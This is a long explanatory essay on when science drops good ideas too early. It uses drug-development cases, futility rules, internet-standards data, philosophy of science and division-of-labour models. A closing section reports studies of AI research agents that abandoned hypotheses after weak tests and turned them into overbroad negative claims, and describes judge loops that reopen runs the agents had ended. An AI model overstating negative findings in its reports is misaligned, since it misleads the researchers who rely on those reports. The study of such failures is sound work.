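Pfizer could reasonably have quit for technical reasons, since nobody had a practical way to keep GLP-1 in the blood. The objection to injections was much weaker, because it was a forecast about what patients and doctors would accept, and no laboratory result could have changed it. It also assumed that patients would always need injections at least daily, but semaglutide later needed only one a week.

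Pfizer's withdrawal probably hurt Pfizer far more than it hurt patients. Other companies and academic groups kept working on GLP-1, and fifteen years from Pfizer's exit to the first approval is not unusually long for a new class of drugs. But Knudsen says the other companies working on obesity "all ran away". If Novo Nordisk had also given up after its first few failures, the delay could have been much longer.

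### Messenger RNA

Cells use messenger RNA (mRNA) as instructions for making proteins. In 1990 researchers at the University of Wisconsin injected mRNA into mouse muscles, which produced the protein it encoded. In principle, doctors could use mRNA to make a patient's body produce almost any protein, including a fragment of a virus that would train the immune system.

Most funders and companies weren't persuaded that mRNA treatments were worth pursuing. The biochemist Katalin Karikó, at the University of Pennsylvania, began applying for grants to develop them in 1990 and was repeatedly rejected. The university demoted her in 1995. Elie Dolgin reports in *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021) that researchers at Merck tested mRNA in mice in the early 1990s as a possible influenza vaccine, then dropped the idea because mRNA was costly and difficult to manufacture.

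The scientific objections were correct at the time. mRNA breaks down easily and is hard to get into cells, and laboratory-made mRNA causes inflammation because the immune system reacts to it as it would to a virus. Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman noticed that natural RNA from mammals, which contains many chemically altered building blocks, provokes a weaker immune reaction. In 2005 they and their colleagues reported that putting such altered blocks into laboratory-made mRNA greatly reduced the reaction. Later they found that the change also made cells produce more protein.

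Other researchers worked out how to deliver mRNA inside tiny fat particles, and both advances went into the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against COVID-19. In their main trials in 2020, each vaccine was about 95% effective at preventing illness. A vaccine that the German company CureVac made with unmodified mRNA was only 48% effective. CureVac used a lower dose and ran its trial when newer variants of the virus were spreading, which may explain part of the gap, but the result is still some evidence that the early worry about unmodified mRNA was justified.

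The grant reviewers could have been right about every known obstacle and still wrong about the direction, because they judged mRNA as it then existed rather than whether someone could fix it. It's hard to blame them much, since other proposals with equally serious obstacles never worked. The university's mistake is easier to identify, because Karikó needed only a modest salary and laboratory space to keep going. She managed to continue by moving between colleagues' departments, so the research survived partly because the decision to drop it wasn't fully enforced.

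### A formal stopping rule: aducanumab

In those four cases, people relied on judgement when they gave up on a direction, often without a written standard. Clinical trials sometimes have an explicit rule. A futility analysis is a check, partway through a trial, of whether the trial still has a reasonable chance of succeeding. If it doesn't, the company can stop, save money and spare patients a treatment that probably doesn't help.

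The check usually relies on conditional power, which is the probability that the finished trial will show a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. If the remaining patients follow the current trend, the conditional power is

Φ((z/√t − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

where t is the fraction of the data collected so far, z is the current benefit divided by its standard error, 1.96 is the usual bar for significance, and Φ is the same bell-curve function as before.

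Suppose a trial stops if its conditional power is below 20% at the halfway point (a z-score below about 0.97). A trial of a useless drug will stop 83% of the time, so the rule saves a lot of money. If the drug works well enough that the full trial would have a 90% chance of success, the rule will still stop the trial about 9% of the time. About half of those stopped trials would have succeeded if they had continued.

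Biogen used a rule of this kind when testing aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 participants in total. It planned to declare futility if conditional power was below 20% in both trials. The analysis used data collected up to December 2018, when 1,748 participants had had the chance to complete the 18 months of treatment. Both trials fell below the threshold, and Biogen stopped them in March 2019.

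More data had come in between December and March, and by then 2,066 participants had had the chance to finish. In October 2019, Biogen announced that the larger dataset gave a different result. According to the final analysis, which Budd Haeberlein and colleagues published in 2022, high-dose patients in EMERGE declined 22% more slowly than those on the placebo, a statistically significant difference. In ENGAGE, the high-dose patients did about 2% worse than the placebo group.

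The futility calculation relied on two weak assumptions. The first was that the drug had the same effect in both trials, which would make it efficient to predict each trial's remaining results from their pooled data. But the trials were diverging, and EMERGE would have passed the threshold on its own data. The second was that later patients would respond like earlier ones. Biogen had changed the protocol in 2017 to let carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's receive the full high dose, so patients who joined later tended to get more of the drug. Biogen argued that this explained much of the difference between the trials.

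Many experts were suspicious of the explanation because it came after the fact. With two trials and two doses, one positive result could be luck. About a third of high-dose patients also developed brain swelling visible on scans, and some may have realized from the extra monitoring that they were taking the real drug. In November 2020, 10 of the 11 outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted against treating EMERGE as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked, and the other was uncertain.

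The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it reduced amyloid, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Several advisers resigned. Medicare, the main US public insurer for older people, restricted coverage largely to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would abandon the drug.

It is still unclear whether the 2019 decision was premature. Lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, later slowed decline by 27% in a large completed trial, so the direction had some value, but that doesn't establish that aducanumab worked. Stopping both aducanumab trials under the futility rule saved part of their cost, but it made the results much harder to interpret and left Biogen, its critics and the FDA to argue over incomplete data.

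### Counting the good ideas that people abandon

To measure how often good ideas get dropped, researchers have to follow a large set of ideas from the start, including the failures, because the rate can't be worked out from famous cases. The economists Bernhard Ganglmair, Timothy Simcoe and Emanuele Tarantino did this for internet standards in *Learning When to Quit*, the source of the earlier figures of 60% publishable and one third surviving.

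Researchers collected 16,091 proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, along with every revision. Authors published about 24% of the proposals and abandoned the rest. Nearly 40% were never revised, but once a proposal reached its fifth version, the chance that its authors would abandon it at that point fell below 10%.

The economists then fitted a model much like the earlier one of waiting for a breakthrough. Here, a breakthrough is a consensus among the task force's members in favour of a proposal. In the best fit, 59% of proposals started out good, and each good one had a 17% chance of a breakthrough per revision. After five revisions without one, a proposal's authors should lower their estimate of the chance that it is good from 59% to 36%. In simulations with these numbers, 31% of good proposals survived.

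The economists inferred this loss from when authors published or abandoned their proposals, and they prove that many different estimates fit the same timing. To get a single estimate, they assumed that a revision costs the same before and after a breakthrough. When they relaxed or changed some of the model's assumptions, the estimated share of good proposals in the whole sample ranged from 42% to 59%. Authors published 15% of the proposals in this part of the analysis, so they published about 26% to 36% of the good ones.

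The results are less reliable for proposals that began inside the task force's own working groups. One version of the model estimates that 32% of these proposals were good, but about 46% were published as standards. This contradicts the model's assumption that only good proposals get published.

"Good" is also a narrow term here, meaning that a proposal could have won a consensus, which depends on more than technical merit. The IRTF, the task force's research counterpart, reviewed failed networking proposals and concluded that a proposal's quality had little to do with whether anyone deployed it. *How not to IETF* (Welzl, Ott and colleagues, 2023) describes standards work as both technical and political. Some of the abandoned proposals were probably publishable but not very useful, and some useful ones may never have had a chance of consensus.

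Losing two thirds of the good ideas doesn't imply that people quit too early. The economists point out that most publishable ideas had a modest payoff and that their authors had other things to do. In their simulations, authors who were too pessimistic still captured much of the value of their projects, while overconfident authors did far worse because they kept revising bad proposals. Simcoe's practical advice, in Boston University's *When to admit failure*, is to "behave as though time is scarce."

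That advice suits internet standards better than it suits the search for a new class of drugs. In the model, every published proposal with the same number of revisions has the same expected value, measured by patent citations, and no proposal is worth a thousand times more than the average. If a few directions are worth that much, pessimism does much more harm, because a pessimist may drop one of them.

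### Sleeping beauties

Researchers also look for neglected ideas in citation records. The bibliometrician Anthony van Raan (2004) used the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield, in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), reported that only about 60 of some 450,000 papers from 1980 fitted their definition of delayed recognition, or roughly one in 7,500.

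The count depends heavily on the cut-off. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) avoided a fixed cut-off by scoring each paper. They drew a straight line on a graph from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year in between, they subtracted the actual citations from the line's height and divided the difference by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The score is the sum of the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 over ten years scores 0, while a paper that has no citations for ten years and then gets 20 scores 90.

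Ke and colleagues calculated this score for more than 22 million papers and found a continuous range of delayed recognition, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Extreme cases were more common than earlier work had suggested. Many neglected papers began to attract citations when researchers in another field found a use for them. For instance, a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide became widely cited about fifty years later because it was useful for making graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

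Sleeping beauties are poor evidence about pruning, however, because a paper can go uncited while its direction thrives, or be heavily cited when nobody is working on its direction any more. The graphite recipe probably needed the discovery of graphene rather than fifty years of further research. Even a perfect count of sleeping beauties would also leave out the worst losses, the papers that deserved attention but never got any, because they look the same as papers that deserved none.

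### Why the famous cases mislead

Suppose a field drops 1,000 directions, 50 of which were worth pursuing further, and someone later revives five of those 50. Historians will write about the five. A reader who knows only those stories will think that dropping a direction is usually a mistake, although it was a mistake only 5% of the time. But the reader will also miss the other 45 mistakes, because nobody found out that those directions were good.

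Historical examples of abandoned ideas are subject to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed some filter. This bias makes the rate of premature abandonment look too high and the number of losses look too low. Adding more examples won't correct either error if they passed the same filter. Few people remember polywater, a supposed new form of water that chemists studied in the 1960s and dropped in the early 1970s, when it turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Chemists were right to drop it, and there was no later vindication to make the story memorable.

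The filter also affects how people tell the stories that survive. People remember Palmer's paper and Minsky and Papert's book each as the sole cause of a decline that had begun earlier. In both cases, the researchers who left had several independent reasons to go. But a story about one bad decision is easier to remember than a gradual loss of interest, and it suggests that someone more open-minded would have avoided the mistake.

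To estimate properly how often science drops ideas too early, researchers would need to list the directions a field was about to drop, choose some at random to continue, and fund those well enough to give each a fair trial. The data on internet standards provide the list but not a random sample that was continued.

### Staying too long

Researchers also keep going when they should stop. One cause is the sunk cost fallacy, which is letting money or effort already spent influence the decision to spend more. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that could spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar can't detect, although a competitor had just begun selling a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million on the project, 41 of 48 people chose to spend the last million, compared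 with 10 of 60 when the project hadn't started.

Past work can be a good reason to continue if it makes future work cheaper or more likely to succeed. For example, a laboratory that has spent five years building an instrument can run its next experiment at little extra cost. It would commit the sunk-cost fallacy if it continued just because it had already spent the five years.

Research on the genetics of depression is a well-documented case of scientists pursuing an idea for too long. From the 1990s, researchers chose genes that seemed biologically relevant, such as one involved in transporting the brain chemical serotonin, and looked for links with depression in samples of a few hundred or a few thousand people. They kept reporting both positive findings and failures to replicate them. Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) tested 18 of these genes, each the subject of at least ten earlier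 studies, in datasets of up to 443,264 people. As a group, the genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes did. Small samples and selective publication had kept producing new results, so there was no plateau to suggest that the idea was failing.

Several drug companies tried to prevent heart disease by blocking CETP, a protein that affects cholesterol. People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and CETP inhibitors raise HDL. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised it in a trial of about 15,000 people, but 93 people taking the drug died, compared with 59 in the control group, and Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006. Roche stopped its trial of dalcetrapib in 2012 because it was unlikely to show a benefit. Eli Lilly's evacetrapib more than doubled HDL but did not reduce heart attacks or strokes, and Lilly gave up on it in 2015. In 2017 Merck reported that anacetrapib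 had reduced major coronary events from 11.8% to 10.8% in a trial of about 30,000 people, but it decided not to seek approval. The four trials enrolled more than 70,000 people, and a drug's effect on HDL turned out to be a poor guide to whether it would prevent heart disease.

Each company had a reason to think its drug would be different. Torcetrapib, for example, raised blood pressure, so its failure could be blamed on the molecule rather than on the idea of blocking CETP. Knudsen's team reasoned the same way about GLP-1 when its first versions failed. GLP-1's record of failed molecules in the mid-1990s was much like that of CETP inhibitors by 2012, so it would have been hard to tell the two apart with a rule based only on those records.

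## Should some researchers stay with a direction that most have left?

Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have argued over whether a record of failures, like that of GLP-1 or the CETP inhibitors, can ever show that it is time to give up on a theory. The early debate was mostly about when a scientist should leave. Later work was about how many scientists should stay, a question that has definite answers, at least in simple models.

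### Progressive and degenerating programmes

On a simple reading of the philosopher Karl Popper, scientists should reject a theory once an experiment contradicts it. Imre Lakatos, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), objected that every theory faces contrary results from the day it is proposed, so this rule would reject them all. He proposed instead to judge whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions. When a prediction fails, the programme's supporters keep the core and change other assumptions.

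In his imaginary example, astronomers see a planet stray from the path that Newton's laws predict. They keep the laws and suggest that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one. When their telescopes find nothing, they suggest that a cloud of dust is hiding it and send a satellite to look for the cloud.

Lakatos offers a way to tell whether changes of this kind are discoveries or excuses. He calls a programme progressive if each new version predicts more than the one before and observations confirm some of the new predictions. He calls it degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures. Because the confirmations can be intermittent, a programme that keeps making new predictions can go a long time without a success and still count as progressive.

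His main example of a programme that recovered began in 1815, when William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. But chlorine's weight seemed to be 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades finding better ways to purify them. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and declared the idea without foundation. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school realised that an element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights that behave identically in chemical reactions. Chlorine is mostly a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

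Lakatos concluded that there had never been a reason to eliminate Prout's programme. But the case supports staying less than it seems to, because chemists who left in 1860 missed very little. As Lakatos admits, the solution came as a by-product of a distant line of research, while Prout's supporters kept trying chemical methods that could not have worked. Their persistence did improve the purification of chemicals.

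Lakatos thought that scientists should drop a research programme only if it degenerates in the long run and a better rival exists, but he didn't say how long the long run is.

### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standard for judging research programmes forbids nothing because it sets no time limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) presents this argument as a dilemma. If scientists must leave degenerating programmes and funders must stop paying for them, the standard will end some programmes that would have recovered. If scientists may stay as long as they like, the standard hardly differs from Feyerabend's slogan, "anything goes".

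Lakatos replied that a philosopher's job is to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists. He said people could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its failures. Feyerabend compared this position to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone. Lakatos died in 1974 without publishing an answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open.

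Even a judgement that a research programme is degenerating can be wrong. With Lakatos's encouragement, his colleague Peter Urbach argued in 1974 that the programme that explained group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one that explained them by heredity. In 1987, James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which genetic differences could not explain, and the environmental programme overtook the hereditarian one.

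Feyerabend's dilemma is less serious if the standard applies to a community rather than to each of its members. Lakatos noted that setbacks lead most scientists to join programmes that offer "cheaper successes", and that this doesn't eliminate the programme they leave. A funder that saw signs of degeneration could support fewer people without cutting the number to zero, but it would still need some way to choose the number.

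### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Larry Laudan's 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems* distinguishes accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing and testing it. A scientist can reasonably pursue a theory that nobody should yet accept. Laudan suggested pursuing whichever line of research is currently solving problems fastest, even if a rival has solved more in total.

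Laudan's rule protects a young direction with few results from being abandoned for an older one with many, but it doesn't protect a direction that has plateaued, because its current rate of progress is close to zero. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, because calculations seemed to show that the necessary forces were impossibly large. Alexander du Toit and a few others continued to develop the theory, and in the 1960s geologists accepted that continents move. Judged by its rate of progress in 1935, the theory would probably have looked like a poor choice.

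As in the earlier calculations about waiting for a breakthrough, an unlikely theory can be worth pursuing if the work takes few resources or success would be very valuable. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that a scientist who works alone and only wants to find the truth should usually work on the theory with the most support, because developing a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more falsehoods. Pursuing the weaker theory makes more sense when other people are already working on the stronger one.

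Staying also has drawbacks, and there is some evidence that long projects seldom produce major results. Sikimić and Radovanovic (2018), in *When Should We Stop Investing in a Scientific Project?*, studied 49 physics experiments at the American laboratory Fermilab. All but one of the projects that produced several very highly cited papers lasted less than three years. However, their data are too weak to support their conclusion that experiments reach a saturation point. The correlation between an experiment's length and its number of papers with 100 to 249 citations was only −0.083, and with 49 experiments it would have to be about 0.28 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Their results also concern single experiments, and a research direction can continue through many of them.

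### Dividing the work

Kitcher imagines two rival theories in 18th-century chemistry. An experiment shifts the evidence from 51–49 in favour of the first theory to 51–49 in favour of the second. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all switch to the second theory at once. Each chemist's decision would be sensible, but the result would be bad for the community, because the theory they abandoned is almost as likely to be right.

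The cost of such a bet is easiest to calculate for methods. Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule, and exactly one of two methods can succeed. The first has a 70% chance of being the right one and the second has a 30% chance. Each chemist who uses the right method has a 50% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. With *n* chemists on the first method and *m* on the second, the chance that someone finds the structure is

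0.7(1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.3(1 − 0.5ᵐ)

| Chemists on the stronger method | Chemists on the weaker method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 84.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 92.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 95.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

The best division assigns four of the ten chemists to the method that all ten consider worse. The first chemist on the weaker method adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success, while a tenth chemist on the stronger method would add less than 0.1, because if that method works, one of the other nine will almost certainly succeed.

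Kitcher's general formula for the best number on the stronger method can be written as

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

where N is the number of workers, p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method is the right one, and k measures how quickly extra workers stop being useful. In the example, k is ln 2 and the formula gives 5.6. The logarithm means that the odds have to be very uneven before everyone should work on the same method. If the weaker method had only a 1% chance of being right, two of the ten chemists should still use it, although they would raise the chance of success by only about half a percentage point.

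This result depends heavily on k. If each chemist has a 10% chance of success with the right method instead of 50%, a tenth person on the stronger method is still quite useful. The best division in the original 70–30 case is then nine to one, which gives a 45.9% chance of success, compared with 45.6% if all ten use the stronger method. So dissenters are most valuable when people on the popular method would mostly duplicate each other's work.

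Some methods also need a critical mass of researchers. In another of Kitcher's models, returns rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as more people join. If it takes four people to realise a method's full potential, one person working alone achieves only about 16% of it. A community that keeps a single dissenter on such a method may gain little, and it would do better to support a small group or nobody.

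Kitcher's chemists can recognise the right answer when they find it. With rival theories, a community that splits may end up no wiser, and even if it settles the question, it will have put less work into the true theory. Kitcher finds that splitting is better if

pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each theory is true, and p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. The value of having everyone work on the true theory is u₁, and having everyone work on the false one loses the same amount. The value of splitting up and settling the question is u₂. Suppose u₂ is half of u₁. If the theories stand at 51–49, splitting is better whenever p is above 4%. At 60–40, p has to be above 40%, and at 90–10 no value of p is high enough. The model therefore supports keeping both theories alive when the evidence is close, but not keeping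 every theory alive forever.

### Getting people to take the weaker method

Kitcher argues that personal ambition, without any wish to help the community, can lead a chemist to choose a method with a 30% chance of being right. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. A chemist who is one of ten on the stronger method has a 7% chance of winning. By switching to the weaker method alone, that chemist would have a 15% chance. Chemists keep switching until three are on the weaker method, when nobody can gain by moving. The community then has a 95.7% chance of success, close to the best possible 97%.

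Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science's priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, helps to divide work efficiently. Society gains little when a second group makes the same discovery, so it makes sense not to reward that group. Compared with a rule that rewards every success, the priority rule moves researchers towards the method with better prospects.

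These arguments require scientists to know roughly how likely each method is to succeed and how many people are using it. Prizes can also fail when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, because the first person to switch gains nothing. Kitcher notes that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once may solve this problem. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) adds that institutions can divide the work deliberately, but scientists may find it hard to change methods without new training.

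### When everyone sees the same results

In Kitcher's example, nobody changes their mind about the methods while working on them. Kevin Zollman used simulations, published in 2007 and 2010, to study what happens when scientists learn from each other's results as they go. The history of ulcer research prompted his 2010 model, though later historical work has weakened that connection.

The 2007 model is a bandit problem with several players. Each agent chooses between an old treatment, known to work 50% of the time, and a new one, which works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. The new treatment is in fact better, but each agent starts with a random belief about how likely that is. In each round, agents who think the new treatment is probably better try it 1,000 times, while the rest use the old one. Each agent then updates its belief using its own results and those of the agents it is connected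 to. It does this by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

The new treatment's advantage is so small that about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials contain more failures than successes. If every agent sees everyone's results, an unlucky set lowers all the agents' confidence in the new treatment at once. When the last agent gives up on it, the group is stuck with the old one, just as Rothschild's shop can get stuck with the worse price. If the agents form a ring in which each sees only two neighbours' results, the effect of unlucky results spreads more slowly. Some agents keep testing the new treatment, and the others can return to it after seeing later results.

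Zollman found that sparsely connected groups were more likely to settle on the better treatment but took longer to do so. Sharing more results gives each agent better evidence at any one moment, but it can also make everyone stop collecting evidence at the same time.

Stubbornness has a similar benefit. When Zollman gave agents initial beliefs that took a lot of evidence to change, fully connected groups became more reliable. But when agents were both very stubborn and poorly connected, many groups failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a group needs "transient diversity", or enough disagreement to test the options properly but not so much that it never uses the answer.

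### How far the effect reaches

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran Zollman's model at least 10,000 times for each of a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard. With ten agents, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Learning is easier at that success rate because only about 5% of batches of 1,000 trials point the wrong way.

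Larger groups also benefit less from sparser connections. With 100 agents and the original success rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Few research programmes would accept a delay that long to avoid an error rate below 1%, especially since an agent with the wrong treatment in this model loses only one success per 1,000 trials.

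The effect may still be important. Rosenstock and colleagues found that it grows when agents collect less data per round, and expensive research often has to rely on small samples. They also point to an experiment in which groups of people searched for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was harder. But they warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which settings of the model.

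They also argue, convincingly, that withholding good data is an odd way to fix a shortage of it. It is better to let everyone see all the results and make sure some people keep testing the unpopular option, or to require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone rejects it. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes try the option that looks worse. The ring does better when they rarely do this, but the fully connected group does better when they do it often, because everyone learns from each test. These differences shrink as the better option becomes easier to identify.

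Copying less eagerly can also help. In simulations of agents searching for better solutions, those that copy a randomly chosen solution better than their own can end up ahead of those that always copy the best one available.

Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever preserves disagreement can also delay agreement on a successful theory. They suggest that funders could coordinate who works on what, which doesn't require scientists to be stubborn or uninformed. Subsidies may also help where people have become too cautious. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, models "pessimism traps", in which people choose less ambitious goals because of what their predecessors did, and designs subsidies to move a community out of them.

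Zollman and his critics modelled human scientists, so their numbers don't carry over directly to AI agents. The nine copies of Claude described by Wen and colleagues were what Zollman would call a fully connected group, since each could read what the others posted to their shared forum. But restricting access to the forum would not necessarily have helped, because limited communication preserves differences that agents already have. Zollman gave his agents random starting beliefs, whereas copies of one model may start with similar ones.

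## Do AI research agents give up on ideas too early?

The few experiments that have followed AI agents closely on open-ended problems suggest that the agents sometimes give up on ideas too early. It is less clear how much they lose by doing so, because hardly anyone has tested whether the dropped ideas would have worked.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues test research agents with what they call a shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the problem.

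The agent's tasks came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The agent also had to test whether the traits affected a behaviour that the agent hadn't trained directly. The second paper was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new records differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that, without access to the correct answers, would go off when accuracy really fell but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

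Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, rented processors and full access to the web. With very little human help, the agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

In pilot runs, agents had committed to an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues told them not to start writing for 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. This didn't solve the problem. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration and meant to compare three methods, but it got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Neither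 agent fundamentally changed course after that, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

### Weak tests, then no retreat

The original authors thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when a test failed. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis and worked down, so each quick rejection left them with a less interesting one.

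Finding no effect in a weak test is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls only to 42%. If a larger experiment with the same false positive rate detects real effects 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 10%. An agent that drops the idea in both cases ignores how much weaker the evidence from the small experiment is.

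The persona agent probably gave up on an idea too early. It set out to show that traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but dropped that claim after an early test found no effect. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, noted that the agent never managed to produce the harmful behaviours it was trying to influence. He thought this was largely because its training sets were small and home-made.

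The TabPFN case is weaker evidence that good ideas were lost. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, wrote that in his experience the signals the agent had tried to use for its alarm don't work. The agent was therefore right to drop them, but it was wrong to conclude that no signal inside the model could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". It dropped a whole direction after testing a few ideas from it.

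Both agents then kept working on what was left. The TabPFN agent wrote a paper arguing that an alarm based on the model's internals had no advantage, and recommended a simpler test that used only the model's predictions. This test scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real changes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to Nguyen, the test was also close to methods other researchers had already published. The persona agent found that its main claim failed once a rival method received the same amount of training, and it also turned its paper into a negative result.

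The agents sent drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the paper, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have given the question to a new subagent with no memory of the failed attempts, but they rarely did, even though they routinely used subagents for other jobs.

Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A software bug reset the agents' sessions 14 times for the TabPFN paper and five times for the persona paper, and the agents lost some of their context each time. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative claim about TabPFN. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of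 them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early belief.

Because their software might have held the agents back, they repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Whenever this agent stopped early, an outer loop had another copy of the model review the draft and then restarted the work. The agent did better in using a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or between groups, but its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

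Kirgis and colleagues say that the rerun reproduced nearly all the earlier failures, but it looks different on early abandonment. Unlike the first agent, which explored too little, the new one explored for too long given its budget. It spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and began to test one of them at scale only after most of the money was gone.

These results are for agents from mid-2026, and not the strongest ones. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They planned to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and, if they could get suitable access, Fable 5 on more papers.

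### Reopening a finished run

Adithya Srinivasan and Devesh Paragiri studied a similar habit in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, the paper mentioned earlier in which an outside loop made an agent continue after it had tried to finish. The agent had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land wildfires burn. The researchers compared demanding instructions, the same instructions plus a paragraph telling the agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields, and a run under the outside loop.

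The extra paragraph made the agent combine several mechanisms earlier, but it still stopped after one shallow pass and its best results were no better. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that instructions are inherently weak here because the agent reads them at the start and nothing can act on them once it has stopped. Their loop waits until the agent has finished an evaluation, sends a summary of the evidence to a judge, and reopens the run if the work doesn't meet the agreed standard. The judge and the agent are both GPT-5.5, so any benefit comes from the judge's separate position rather than greater ability.

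The loop can also reject an agent's preferred result. In one run, two versions of an agent's formula scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall. That gap is within the noise, but the higher-scoring version lowered the score for northern forests by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other. The judge chose the lower-scoring version, the better formula, which an agent that followed the overall score would have dropped.

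There is little evidence so far that reopening a run leads to better discoveries. The clearest case is a single run, and one of the strongest formulas came from a run without the reopening loop. Srinivasan and Paragiri don't estimate how often the loop changes the outcome. The GPT-5.6 Sol rerun also had a loop that restarted the agent, and it produced more work but not a better paper. Reopening prevents an agent from quitting early, but the agent still needs a good idea and a proper test for it.

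### How often agents quit

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger sample of 800 runs. Its 100 tasks were based on published papers from seven scientific domains. Each task described the state of a field and an open question but withheld the paper's answer. Eight combinations of a language model and agent software each attempted every task once. An AI judge then read the logs, code, data and reports and looked for 45 kinds of failure.

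The judge found premature termination, defined as giving up at the first sign of trouble in carrying out the work, in 129 runs (16.1%), and a milder or less certain form in another 108. The rate ranged from 6% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 44% for GPT-5 mini. Without GPT-5 mini, the average would be about 12%.

| Failure | All 800 runs | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
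| Quits at the first sign of trouble | 16.1% | 6% | 7% | 44% |
| Mistakes a system fault for a failed method | 6.4% | 6% | 2% | 13% |
| Considers too narrow a range of hypotheses | 23.0% | 17% | 25% | 35% |
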